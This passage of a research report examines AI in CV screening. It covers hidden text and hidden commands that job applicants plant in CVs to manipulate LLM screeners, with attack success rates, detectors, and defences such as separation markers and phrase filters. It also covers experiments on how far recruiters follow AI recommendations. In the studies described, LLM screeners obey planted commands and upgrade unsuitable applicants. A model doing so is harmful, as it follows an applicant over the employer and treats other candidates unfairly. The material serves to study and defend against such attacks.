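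All four kinds of text worked more than 80% of the time on the other two set-ups, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both with minimal reasoning. When the team let GPT-5 mini reason at length, the average success rate fell to about 20%. Employers therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer, especially if they choose the fastest and cheapest setting.

Most applicants who hide text seem to use keywords, the kind of hidden text that least affects an LLM reading the whole CV. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords are more reliable than hidden commands, because many systems sort CVs into fields and match keywords before an LLM assesses them. Which works better probably depends on the system. Hidden skills should have more effect in a product that counts matching terms, and hidden commands in one that asks an LLM for an overall verdict. Neither team tested a commercial product.

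Mu and colleagues also tested whether manipulation could promote plainly unsuitable applicants. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 of the pairs and unanimously rated 19 as no match. Without added text, the models rejected 94.7% of these. With it, they upgraded 42.2% to a potential or strong match, averaged over all models and kinds of text. The sample is small, but this is the clearest evidence here that manipulation can create the conditions for a commission error.

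Some recruiters doubt that hidden text helps applicants. According to People Matters, one human resources director argued that recruiters read applications in batches and stop when they have enough suitable people. This would reduce the effect of hidden text if recruiters read applications in order of arrival, but if they read in order of score, stopping early makes a high rank more valuable.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

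The most direct way to find hidden text is to compare what a person would see with what the software extracted. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that do this. The first uses fixed rules to find text a reader could not see, then has an LLM classify each passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The second gives an image-capable model both a picture of each page and the extracted text, and asks which words are missing from the picture.

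The team checked samples by hand to measure precision, the share of flagged CVs that contained deliberately hidden text. Precision was 86% for the first detector and 93% for the second. The first took just over a second per CV and would cost about $20 for the whole collection. The second took 25 seconds per CV, would cost about $2,680, and often ran out of time on very long CVs.

Ordinary tools for detecting prompt injection did badly on the same material. The researchers ran three such tools on a mix of 100 manipulated CVs and 9,900 clean ones. Two found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87, but only because it flagged nearly every CV. A hidden list of programming languages reads like any other, so the wording alone provides little evidence of manipulation.

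A precision of 86% means that about one in seven flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. Among the 62,029 CVs that both detectors processed, the first would have wrongly flagged about 110 people, or one in 560, and the second about 44, or one in 1,400. At 242 applications per opening, the first detector would wrongly flag someone in roughly two out of five openings. Ordinary features such as decorative lettering, remnants of a watermark or an unusual header caused the false flags. The second detector often made mistakes because the model labelled visible text as hidden.

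The researchers checked 100 CVs that both detectors had flagged, and all 100 had been manipulated. An employer that acted only when both detectors flagged a CV could avoid nearly all unfair accusations, but it would miss nearly 30% of the manipulated CVs that at least one detector found.

Even when a CV is correctly flagged for hidden text, the applicant may not have meant to cheat. Kingery reports that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. The consequences for the applicant can still be serious. Sada El-Balad's *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف* reports that the head of a company called Zerolook tested about a fifth of some 350 CVs for two engineering jobs and found one with a hidden command. The company rejected the applicant, who had relevant experience, and barred them from applying again.

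Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a person, with the hidden passage attached, rather than rejecting them automatically. He points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has access to, so wrong flags will probably affect some applicants more than others. A reviewer can accept a flag as uncritically as a score, since both are automated outputs, but showing the passage makes the flag quick to check. Barach also recommends a gentler option, which is to extract and score only the text that appears on the page. This removes the advantage of hiding text, and an applicant whose header confused the software loses only that header from the scored text.

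### Separating the CV from the instructions

Another defence leaves the hidden text in the CV but tries to stop the model from following it. ResumeShield, Barach's open-source tool, places the CV between markers that the applicant cannot reproduce. The employer instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as material to assess, never as instructions to follow. The tool also filters out hidden text and known manipulation phrases beforehand.

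Barach tested it on 104 artificial documents, 72 of them manipulated. All 72 attacks succeeded with no defence, 16.7% succeeded with the filters alone, and none succeeded with the separation alone. However, he used a simulated screener instead of a real LLM and programmed it to obey text outside the markers and ignore commands inside them, so the zero follows from that rule. Barach acknowledges this and expects some attacks to succeed with a real model. He also reports no wrong flags among the 32 clean CVs, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. The documents included no PDFs, the format that Zhang and colleagues examined.

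Tests on real models give a better idea of how well separation works. Akdemir and Levy work for the job site Indeed, which had found hidden commands in real CVs. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, they inserted ten different commands into CVs and tested five OpenAI models with various defences. They counted an attack as successful if the model became significantly less likely to report that a CV lacked evidence for one of the employer's criteria.

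Averaged over all the defences, the attacks' success rate ranged from 0.8% on o4-mini, a reasoning model, to 52.1% on GPT-4.1 mini. In one group of set-ups, marking the CV as untrusted reduced the rate only slightly on its own, from 34–54% to 30–48%. Adding an explanation of what the marking meant, which is close to ResumeShield's design, reduced it to 14–30%. The most effective version also put warnings directly before and after the CV and told the model that the applicant was trying to manipulate it. With this version, no attack had a statistically significant effect on four of the five models, but two of the ten commands still worked on the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano. Each test covered 485 criteria, so smaller effects may have gone undetected.

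Warning a model about cheating can also hurt applicants who have hidden nothing. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, the share of unaltered CVs it accepted fell by more than a quarter, from 46.2% to 33.7%. When they instead trained a model to recognise foreign instructions, acceptance fell to 35.9%, and with both defences together to 26.8%.

Akdemir and Levy saw no such harm when they told the models that every CV contained an attack, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they looked mainly at one kind of label and did not measure whether the rest of the output got worse. The wording of the warnings may also explain part of the difference. Akdemir and Levy told the model to ignore the applicant's commands and continue the assessment, while Mu and colleagues told it to reject the applicant, so a mistaken suspicion did far more damage in the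 latter case.

Separating instructions from the CV text also doesn't solve the more common problem of hidden text that contains no command. A model that treats the whole CV as material to assess will still count a hidden certificate in the applicant's favour, because the certificate is not an instruction. Nine in ten flagged CVs contain no command, and for these the employer still has to compare the extracted text with the page. If the applicant puts the false certificate on the page itself, neither defence works, and someone has to ask to see the certificate.

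## How far reviewers follow the recommendation

If a reviewer has already accepted the score, nobody will check for a false certificate. To measure how often reviewers follow a recommendation, researchers show people CVs with one attached, have them or others judge comparable CVs without one, and compare the choices. Results vary widely. In one experiment the recommendation seems to have determined about four in five choices, while in another, HR and banking professionals mostly decided independently of it.

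Since agreement alone doesn't prove reliance, the comparison has to allow for the choices people would have made anyway. Suppose 40% of reviewers pick applicant A unaided, and 70% pick A when the software recommends A. If a share *r* of reviewers adopt the recommendation without any judgement of their own, and the others choose as they would have done unaided, then 0.7 = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.4, which gives *r* = 0.5. This share is the reliance rate. In general:

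*r* = (share choosing A with the recommendation − share choosing A unaided) / (1 − share choosing A unaided)

None of the researchers calculated *r* this way, but it can be derived from their published percentages and makes their experiments roughly comparable. The measure is crude because a reviewer who reads every CV, finds two applicants equally good and lets the score decide counts the same as one who read none of them.

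### Choosing between equally good applicants

The largest effect comes from the University of Washington experiment, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) describe in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had usable data from 528 of them. Each participant was given a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. That left about a minute for each serious applicant, a pace meant to resemble real screening. The CVs disappeared when the time ran out.

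Four of the five applicants were qualified, and all of them were men. Two had names and club memberships that suggested they were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was suited to a different job and was included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants who left him out picked three of the four qualified applicants, so they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often they chose both white applicants.

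Participants did this four times, the first time without AI. The other three rounds came in random order, each with a different set of recommendations. The neutral set recommended one white applicant and one other. The severe set recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderate set leaned the same way as the severe one for well-paid jobs, but less consistently. The team had fixed the recommendations in advance, so no model ran during the experiment. The moderate set is still fairly realistic, because the team based how often it leaned that way on the preferences of three embedding models in a simulated screening.

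These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Recommendation | Share of recommendations favouring white applicants | Probability of a mostly white selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Moderate, for white applicants | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Severe, for white applicants | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moderate, for the other group | 0.26 | 0.25 |
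| Severe, for the other group | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The reliance rate under severe recommendations was 81% in both directions. For low-paid jobs such as usher or housekeeper, the probability was 0.41 without AI and moved to 0.85 or 0.14 under severe recommendations, which gives reliance rates of 74% and 67%. Practice or boredom could explain some of the change, because the round without AI always came first. That is less likely for well-paid jobs, because the neutral round came later and produced almost the same result as the round without AI.

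Participants favoured one group of candidates 90% of the time under the most extreme advice and 75% of the time under moderate bias. They would have favoured that group about half the time anyway, so the 90% figure is not the rate at which they followed the AI. It also doesn't describe recruiters, because the participants were members of the public, and the largest share, 39%, reported only a small amount of experience in hiring and managing people.

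In the moderate rows, people's choices match the AI's recommendations almost exactly on average, which Wilson and colleagues interpret as very close adherence. The averages would also match if some people overruled the AI in one direction and others in the opposite direction. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that two rates are equal.

The bigger problem is that the CVs were equally good. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each job, 40 other Prolific users rated them, and the team kept the four with the most similar ratings. The remaining differences were weak in 12 of the 16 jobs, though they were strong for home health aides, and each work history had only about five ratings. A participant who read all four qualified CVs carefully would usually have found little difference in quality, so letting the AI break the tie would have been reasonable. The experiment therefore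 measures deference to the AI, but it can't show that people miss a worse applicant when the AI recommends one, because the AI never did. The distinction matters less for the applicants, since always breaking ties the same way still shuts out one group.

The one clearly worse applicant, the man suited to another job, was never recommended, but participants still picked him in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). The team excluded those rounds, along with others affected by an error in the recommendation rates, which left 1,526. The results therefore cover the more attentive choices, and even in those, participants followed the recommendations closely.

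Participants who thought poorly of the recommendations often still followed them. Those who rated the quality as poor after the task had still become 44.6% less likely to make a mostly white selection for a well-paid job when severely biased advice favoured the other group. The accompanying chart plots differences in probability, so this presumably means percentage points, which would be nearly all of the 49 points they started from. Among participants who rated the advice as unimportant, the shift for these jobs was only 4% when it favoured white applicants, but 49.3% when it favoured the other group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily notice and resist a bias that fits a familiar stereotype. These are exploratory subgroup comparisons, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but they are a good reason not to judge reliance by asking reviewers whether the AI influenced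 them.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses people's speed at sorting words and pictures to estimate how closely they associate two ideas, in this case race and social status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious-bias training, so the team gave it to some participants before the CV task and to the rest afterwards. According to Wilson and colleagues, taking the test first can make people 13% more likely to select applicants who don't fit the stereotype for the job. For well-paid jobs, preference rose by 13.0% for Black applicants and 12.7% for Hispanic applicants. For low-paid jobs, preference for Asian applicants fell by 12.6%.

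The statistical support for this is weak. The order of the two tasks significantly affected how choices varied between well-paid and low-paid jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. The significant effect also pools rounds with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how people respond to recommendations. At most, it suggests that people choose less stereotypically after taking the test. The analysis found no significant sign that they also become better at resisting a biased recommendation, and a participant's score on the test didn't help to predict their choices.

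### Choosing when one applicant is better

To test whether reviewers notice when an applicant is worse, researchers need CVs of unequal quality and some advice that is plainly wrong. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) used both in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* Their 694 participants were French professionals who select staff as part of their work, and half had at least three years' experience of doing so. The participants compared two short CVs for an HR manager job. One applicant matched the job description exactly, and the other had less suitable experience, education, languages and management skills.

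Some recruiters saw no recommendation. Others saw one from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm made by a fictional start-up, and in each case the advice favoured either the better or the weaker applicant. The recruiters then scored both CVs, chose the one they thought better and said how far they trusted the advice.

Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale, and the gap was about the same when the advice was wrong. But they followed the algorithm's wrong advice more often. Without advice, 35.8% put the weaker CV first. This rose only to 40% when the human expert wrongly recommended that CV, but to 55.4% when the algorithm did. The scores showed the same pattern, with the better CV going from about half a point ahead, out of ten, to about 0.2 behind.

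By these figures, the recruiters' reliance rate was about 31% for the algorithm's wrong advice and 7% for the human's. The first figure is imprecise because each group had only about 140 people. The 20-point rise in wrong choices it is based on could plausibly have been anything from 8 to 31 points. Correct advice from the algorithm seems to have had a much smaller effect than wrong advice. The published totals imply that a little under 70% of recruiters chose the better CV with correct advice, compared with 64.2% without advice.

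Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux describe this as typical of automation bias but do not claim that automation bias caused it. More than a third of the recruiters preferred the weaker CV with no advice at all, so many of the wrong choices would have happened anyway. Recruiters may also have assumed that the algorithm had spotted something they had missed. This second explanation seems less distinct from automation bias than they suggest. Reviewers show automation bias when they can see that one CV is weaker but let the software replace their own judgement because they assume it knows better.

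In a larger project, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) gave each participant both right and wrong advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports their five experiments in Germany, with 1,403 participants. Most were students, but one experiment used 242 people who worked in HR, more than half of them in recruitment. Each participant checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Half the applicants met the criteria, so each decision could be scored as right or wrong. The advice was right three-quarters of the time.

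The HR employees, who had 45 seconds per CV, judged 68.2% of applicants correctly without advice. With correct advice they got 71.4% right, and with wrong advice 55.9%. These figures combine advice said to come from an AI with advice said to come from a colleague, because the stated source made no significant difference to accuracy. The four student experiments gave similar results, with 68–73% correct unaided, 73–78% after correct advice and 58–63% after wrong advice. In one of these, the students had unlimited time for each CV, and wrong advice still cut their accuracy from 72.7% to 62.1%. Three of the experiments also tested explanations of the AI's verdict, which did not help people recognise wrong advice.

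When the advice was wrong, the reliance rate was 18% for the HR employees and 13–16% for the students. That is far lower than in the University of Washington experiment, and most people who agreed with a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake without the advice. But participants who followed wrong advice did not seem to notice that it was wrong, since they rated its quality about as highly as those who followed correct advice.

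The same numbers can also support the criticism that people rely on AI too little. An HR employee who copied every recommendation without opening a CV would have scored 75%. The average employee who reviewed CVs with advice scored about 67.5%, slightly below the group without any. Out of 16 recommendations, that employee accepted about two of the four wrong ones and rejected between three and four of the twelve correct ones, so rejecting good advice caused more errors than following bad advice. Whether human review helps depends on how accurate the software is. If the advice had been right only half the time, copying it would have scored 50%, and human review would have improved the result.

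### Correcting scores that penalise one group

In the experiments described so far, people received a plain recommendation that they could accept or reject. Many real products give a score instead, which a reviewer can mentally adjust by a few points. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 German speakers, nearly four-fifths of whom had no experience in human resources, to try out a hiring algorithm on applicants for two jobs, manager and software developer. For each job, participants saw eight short profiles, each with a photo, a name and a score out of 100, and could change any score with a slider.

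The profiles came in pairs with equivalent qualifications. For half the participants, the two profiles in a pair had nearly the same score. For the other half, applicants with Turkish names scored ten points below their German counterparts and never appeared among the two finalists.

Participants changed the biased scores by 11.8 points on average, compared with 9.5 for the fair scores. Overall, the changes were in the right direction, raising Turkish applicants' scores a little and lowering those of German applicants. Based on the paper's averages, these changes closed about four points of the ten-point gap, ranging from two points in one pair to nearly seven in another. More than half of the unjustified penalty therefore remained, although everything participants needed to spot it was on the same screen as the score.

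Few participants could say what had happened. When the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 41% of those shown biased scores said yes. So did 12% of those shown fair scores, which suggests that some of the 41% were guessing. People who made larger corrections were no more likely to report the bias. They may have been fixing individual scores that looked wrong without noticing that the errors all affected the same group.

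Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also tested selective adherence, the idea that people follow an algorithm mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had proposed it after an experiment of their own. Their participants showed no general automation bias, but they relied more on an algorithm when it gave a negative verdict on someone from a negatively stereotyped minority. If the same holds in hiring, a reviewer with a low opinion of Turkish applicants would not correct low scores given to them.

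The evidence for this is weak. The researchers compared three measures of attitude with the size of the corrections for each of the two jobs, and only one of the six correlations was significant. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made larger changes to the scores for the manager's job, but this accounted for about 2% of the variation. With six correlations tested, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance. The measure of correction size also adds up changes in both directions, so it doesn't show that these participants moved the scores in favour of Turkish applicants. Negative feelings had a slightly clearer link with failing to notice the bias, but explained only about 5% of the variation. In this experiment, people with all sorts of attitudes left most of the penalty in place, though prejudice may well affect which scores a reviewer questions.

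### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The largest experiment with professionals had results that differ most from the others. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

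The applicants were real people who had earlier done a simple job, adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The 706 HR professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers chose borrowers in a similar set-up. Instead of CVs, the HR professionals saw a table of each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

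Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time than they did with their own choices. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they would otherwise have agreed with the AI half the time, that is a reliance rate of 10%. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

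Even this weak influence changed who was hired. Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. A small effect in the same direction across thousands of decisions can change the share of each group hired, even if no individual reviewer seems to rely on the software.

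EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's in-house policy research team, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The following January, its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow advice from an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both statements are true, but the second can give the impression that people often followed the AI, when they were unlikely to follow it in either case.

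Gaudeul and colleagues also write that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This can happen without selective adherence, which would require people to give the advice itself more weight when it suits them. A reviewer who slightly prefers men and gives a little weight to whatever the AI recommends will agree with it more often when it recommends a man, because the two influences add up. The experiment points away from selective adherence, because participants' own preferences affected their choices equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI.

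The professionals in the European experiment showed algorithm aversion if the term only means making too little use of good advice. So did the HR employees who overruled correct advice in Cecil and colleagues' experiment. But nobody in the European experiment received the same advice from a person, so the result can't show that the professionals discounted it because it came from a machine. The two research teams that compared human and AI advice found little sign of aversion in people's decisions. In Cecil and colleagues' first experiment, students did slightly better with advice from a colleague than from an AI, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for factors such as attitudes to AI, and the HR employees showed no such difference. The French recruiters said they trusted the human more but gave more weight to the algorithm. Much of the earlier evidence for aversion in hiring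 rests on what people say they trust, and the French result is a reason to give that evidence less weight.

Participants in these experiments never learned which recommendations had been wrong, so the best-known cause of aversion, seeing the algorithm make a mistake, was also missing. Recruiters at work seldom learn this either. Thirteen of the professionals gave interviews after the European experiment, and their concerns included the lack of feedback on how well they and the AI had done. They also doubted that an AI could judge an interview, which may help explain why they gave its grades so little weight.

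### Why the results differ

The table sets the five experiments side by side. The reliance rates are estimates from published percentages.

| Study | Sample | Task | Error in the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 US online participants | Pick three of five CVs in four minutes | Favours one racial group among equally good applicants | *r* of 67–81% under severe bias |
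| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | 694 French professionals who select staff | Choose between a better and a weaker CV | Recommends the weaker CV | Wrong choices rise from 36% to 55%; *r* about 31% |
| Cecil and colleagues | 242 HR employees and 1,161 students in Germany | Check 16 CVs against set criteria | Wrong verdict on one CV in four | HR employees' accuracy falls from 68% to 56%; *r* about 18% |
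| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | 260 German speakers, mostly without HR experience | Adjust the scores of eight applicants for each of two jobs | Turkish applicants score ten points too low | About four of the ten points corrected; 41% report the bias |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Choose between applicants in 12 pairs of profiles | Favours men and Germans | Higher-graded applicant chosen about 55% of the time; *r* perhaps 10% |

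Professional experience probably doesn't explain the differences, even though the highest reliance rate comes from members of the public and the lowest from professionals. Experience doesn't help in the individual experiments that allow a direct comparison. Cecil and colleagues' HR employees were misled at least as much as the students. In the University of Washington data, hiring experience did not help predict people's choices. Among the French recruiters, those with more expertise were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, although this result was exploratory. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites another experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better of two AIs.

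A better explanation is how much the CVs helped people choose between applicants. Reliance was highest where the applicants were equally good and nothing in their CVs contradicted the recommendation. It was lower where one applicant was better but many recruiters couldn't tell, and lower again where participants had a list of criteria to check. The University of Washington design also made the advice easy to follow. The severe advice named two people for three places, so participants could accept both and still choose the third freely.

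The European experiment doesn't fit this pattern, since its profiles gave no clear answer either and reliance was still the lowest of all. It differed from the other studies in how it presented the choice. Before seeing any applicants, participants had to say which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, and the researchers then showed them a table of their answers. Participants saw the AI's preferences in the same format. Writing down their own preferences first may have given them something to compare the advice with, but this is a guess, because the experiment had no group that skipped this step. The task may also have lowered reliance, since HR staff might reasonably doubt that someone's age and income predict how fast they add numbers.

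Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Gaudeul and colleagues saw people pass up advice that would have benefited them and called it aversion, while Cecil and colleagues saw people accept wrong advice and called it overreliance. Both can happen in the same group, as the HR employees showed. It is therefore more useful for an employer to measure how often its reviewers accept a wrong score and how often they overrule a right one than to ask whether they trust AI too much or too little.

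None of the five experiments tested people on the kind of output they would now see at work, an LLM's score with a fluent paragraph justifying it. The French one came out before ChatGPT existed. People's views of AI have probably changed since then, and nobody can tell from these results whether reliance has risen or fallen.

All five also showed participants every applicant, so they can measure whether a reviewer accepts a bad recommendation for a CV on the screen, but not the omission error in which the reviewer never opens the CV. For an applicant ranked 200th out of 242, the omission error is likely to be a much larger risk, and reviewing the top 20 more carefully will not reduce it. Recruiters at Jobindex, however, supplement the software's recommendations with their own manual searches, which gives them a chance of finding someone the software missed.

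The University of Washington result may be the most relevant one near the shortlist cut-off, even though it came from equal CVs. If competition is as close as Castleman and colleagues expect, reviewers will often fill the last few places from candidates they can hardly tell apart. The employer loses little by letting the score decide between them, but the score then determines which applicants get an interview.

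## Why reviewers stop checking

Reviewers can stop checking scores for several reasons, and the reason affects whether they notice a wrong score when they do read a CV. Someone who skips CVs to save effort may spot the error as soon as they read one, while someone whose judgement has already shifted towards the score may read every line and still give a rating too close to it. Heavy workloads, worry about blame and a fluent written summary can also discourage checking. Researchers have tested only some of these explanations on recruiters, and most experiments with LLM output involve other tasks.

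### The return on effort

Dell'Acqua's 2022 Harvard Business School working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, expresses the effort explanation mathematically. In his model, an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and the reviewer sees a score *s* between 0 and 1. The reviewer can act on the score or spend time and effort *C* to find out whether the applicant is suitable. A correct decision is worth 1, and *C* is measured on the same scale.

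The tool's precision is *a*. Suitable applicants' scores have the density *a·s*^(*a*−1), so they cluster nearer to 1 as *a* rises. Unsuitable applicants' scores follow the mirror image, *a*(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). When *a* = 1, both groups get the same spread of scores and the score is worthless. If a share *p* of all applicants is suitable, the probability that an applicant with score *s* is suitable is:

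*P* = *p·s*^(*a*−1) / [*p·s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

Suppose the score implies a probability *P* that the candidate is suitable. A reviewer who follows the score is right with probability *P* or 1−*P*, whichever is larger. A reviewer who checks the CV is always right but spends effort *C*, so if a correct decision is worth 1, checking is worth 1−*C*. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1−*C*. If *C* is 0.2, the reviewer opens the CV only when the score leaves them less than 80% sure of the right decision.

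Suppose half the applicants are suitable and one of them scores 0.7. If *a* = 2, that applicant is suitable with a probability of 70%, and the reviewer opens the CV. If *a* = 3, the same score means 84%, and the reviewer accepts it unread. A better tool makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them goes through unchecked. With a cost of 0.2 and half the applicants suitable, the model gives these results:

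| Accuracy of the tool alone | Share of CVs checked | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% |

Dell'Acqua's central result is that accuracy falls and then recovers as the tool improves. But the fall from the 75% tool to the 85% tool is tiny, and whether it happens at all depends on how much effort checking takes. If the effort is set at 0.1, the better tool lowers final accuracy from 99.0% to 98.4%. If it is set at 0.3, the better tool raises accuracy from 91.0% to 92.9%. The model shows that better AI can lead to worse decisions, not that it usually will. In all three cases the reviewer gains from the better tool, because the effort saved is worth more to them than any accuracy lost, but an employer who cares only about the decisions may lose.

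The model also assumes that a reviewer who makes the effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua chose this to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would remain without it. But it also means that distrusting the tool never makes a reviewer's decisions worse in the model, whereas real reviewers can read a CV carefully and still overrule a correct score.

For hiring, the model predicts that reviewers will read the CVs with middling scores and skip those with very high or very low ones. A good driver who scored 5 out of 100 would then be less likely to have their CV read than one who scored 45. The model also predicts less checking when reviewers believe the tool is more accurate, so a vendor's exaggerated claim could reduce checking as much as a real improvement would.

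People who use AI for other work describe something similar. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), they said they checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Not all of this was deliberate. One participant did not notice that they had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that did not exist.

Correcting an error also takes effort, even after someone has found it. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, some participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a wrong AI suggestion. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to flag the error. By the same logic, reviewers would probably rely more on CV scores if hiring software asked for a written reason when they overruled a score but not when they accepted it.

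### Whether better AI made recruiters worse

Dell'Acqua tested his theory on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them through a freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer for each one. The recruiters had to click to reveal each part of a CV, and he recorded how much they opened.

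One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them which. None of the tools was an LLM. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. He also excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters with 32 applications each. The figures below combine the no-AI averages with his estimates of each tool's effect:

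| Tool | Agreed with the tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The experiment is well known for a conclusion that these figures don't support. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the advantage of the weaker tool "clear and striking".

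Recruiters with the 85% tool were right slightly more often than those without AI, though the difference could be chance. They were right one percentage point less often than recruiters with the 75% tool, a gap that chance would easily explain (p = 0.52). The evidence favoring the 75% tool comes from a second measure, a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, recruiters with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

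The better tool did not make recruiters noticeably lazier either, as they spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI. Recruiters with the weaker 75% tool took ten seconds longer, though they did not open significantly more of each CV. Their advantage over recruiters without AI did not grow, at 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second. This does not support Mollick's claim that they improved their skills, or the similar claim Dell'Acqua makes in his abstract.

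Collins objects, more basically, that the 85% tool would have beaten both groups on its own. Its users were right 74.4% of the time and would have gained more than ten percentage points by always following its recommendations. Users of the 75% tool did about as well as the tool itself, so the extra time they spent added almost no accuracy.

The published figures also imply that recruiters using the 85% tool lost those ten points by overruling more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. They appear to have corrected about half of its mistakes, but there were far fewer of those to correct. These recruiters were paying enough attention to overrule one recommendation in four, but they had trouble choosing which ones to overrule.

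By the same calculation, users of the 75% tool, who were right 75.4% of the time but agreed with it in only 53% of cases, would have had to overrule about 95% of its mistakes and 31% of its correct recommendations. This is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time and Dell'Acqua's instructions described the tool's mistakes as close calls. The agreement figure may therefore be too low, or may measure something other than simple agreement.

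Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker tool almost entirely to experienced recruiters. Among those who reported considerable experience in HR, the weaker tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% tool by 1.0. Among the less experienced, the weaker tool raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% tool by 2.5. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect tool, 10.9 points compared with 16.8 for the less experienced, which fits his view that they are more inclined to think for themselves, even when they shouldn't. But the less experienced group had only 49 people, about a dozen per condition, and he reports no test of whether the two groups differed. This is too little evidence for an employer to conclude that experienced staff need a weaker tool.

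It is also unclear why users of the weaker tool slowed down. Dell'Acqua told one group that the tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to reappear. If he is right about the words, an employer could get reviewers to pay closer attention by describing a good tool less favourably, without making the tool worse.

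Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, but few employers know their tool's accuracy as Dell'Acqua did.

### Anchoring on the score

Saving effort explains why a reviewer leaves a CV unopened, but anchoring can mislead even a reviewer who reads it. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 put it at 25%, and those who saw 65 put it at 45%.

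A CV score usually contains some information, unlike the wheel, so it can be sensible to move towards it. Psychologists measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

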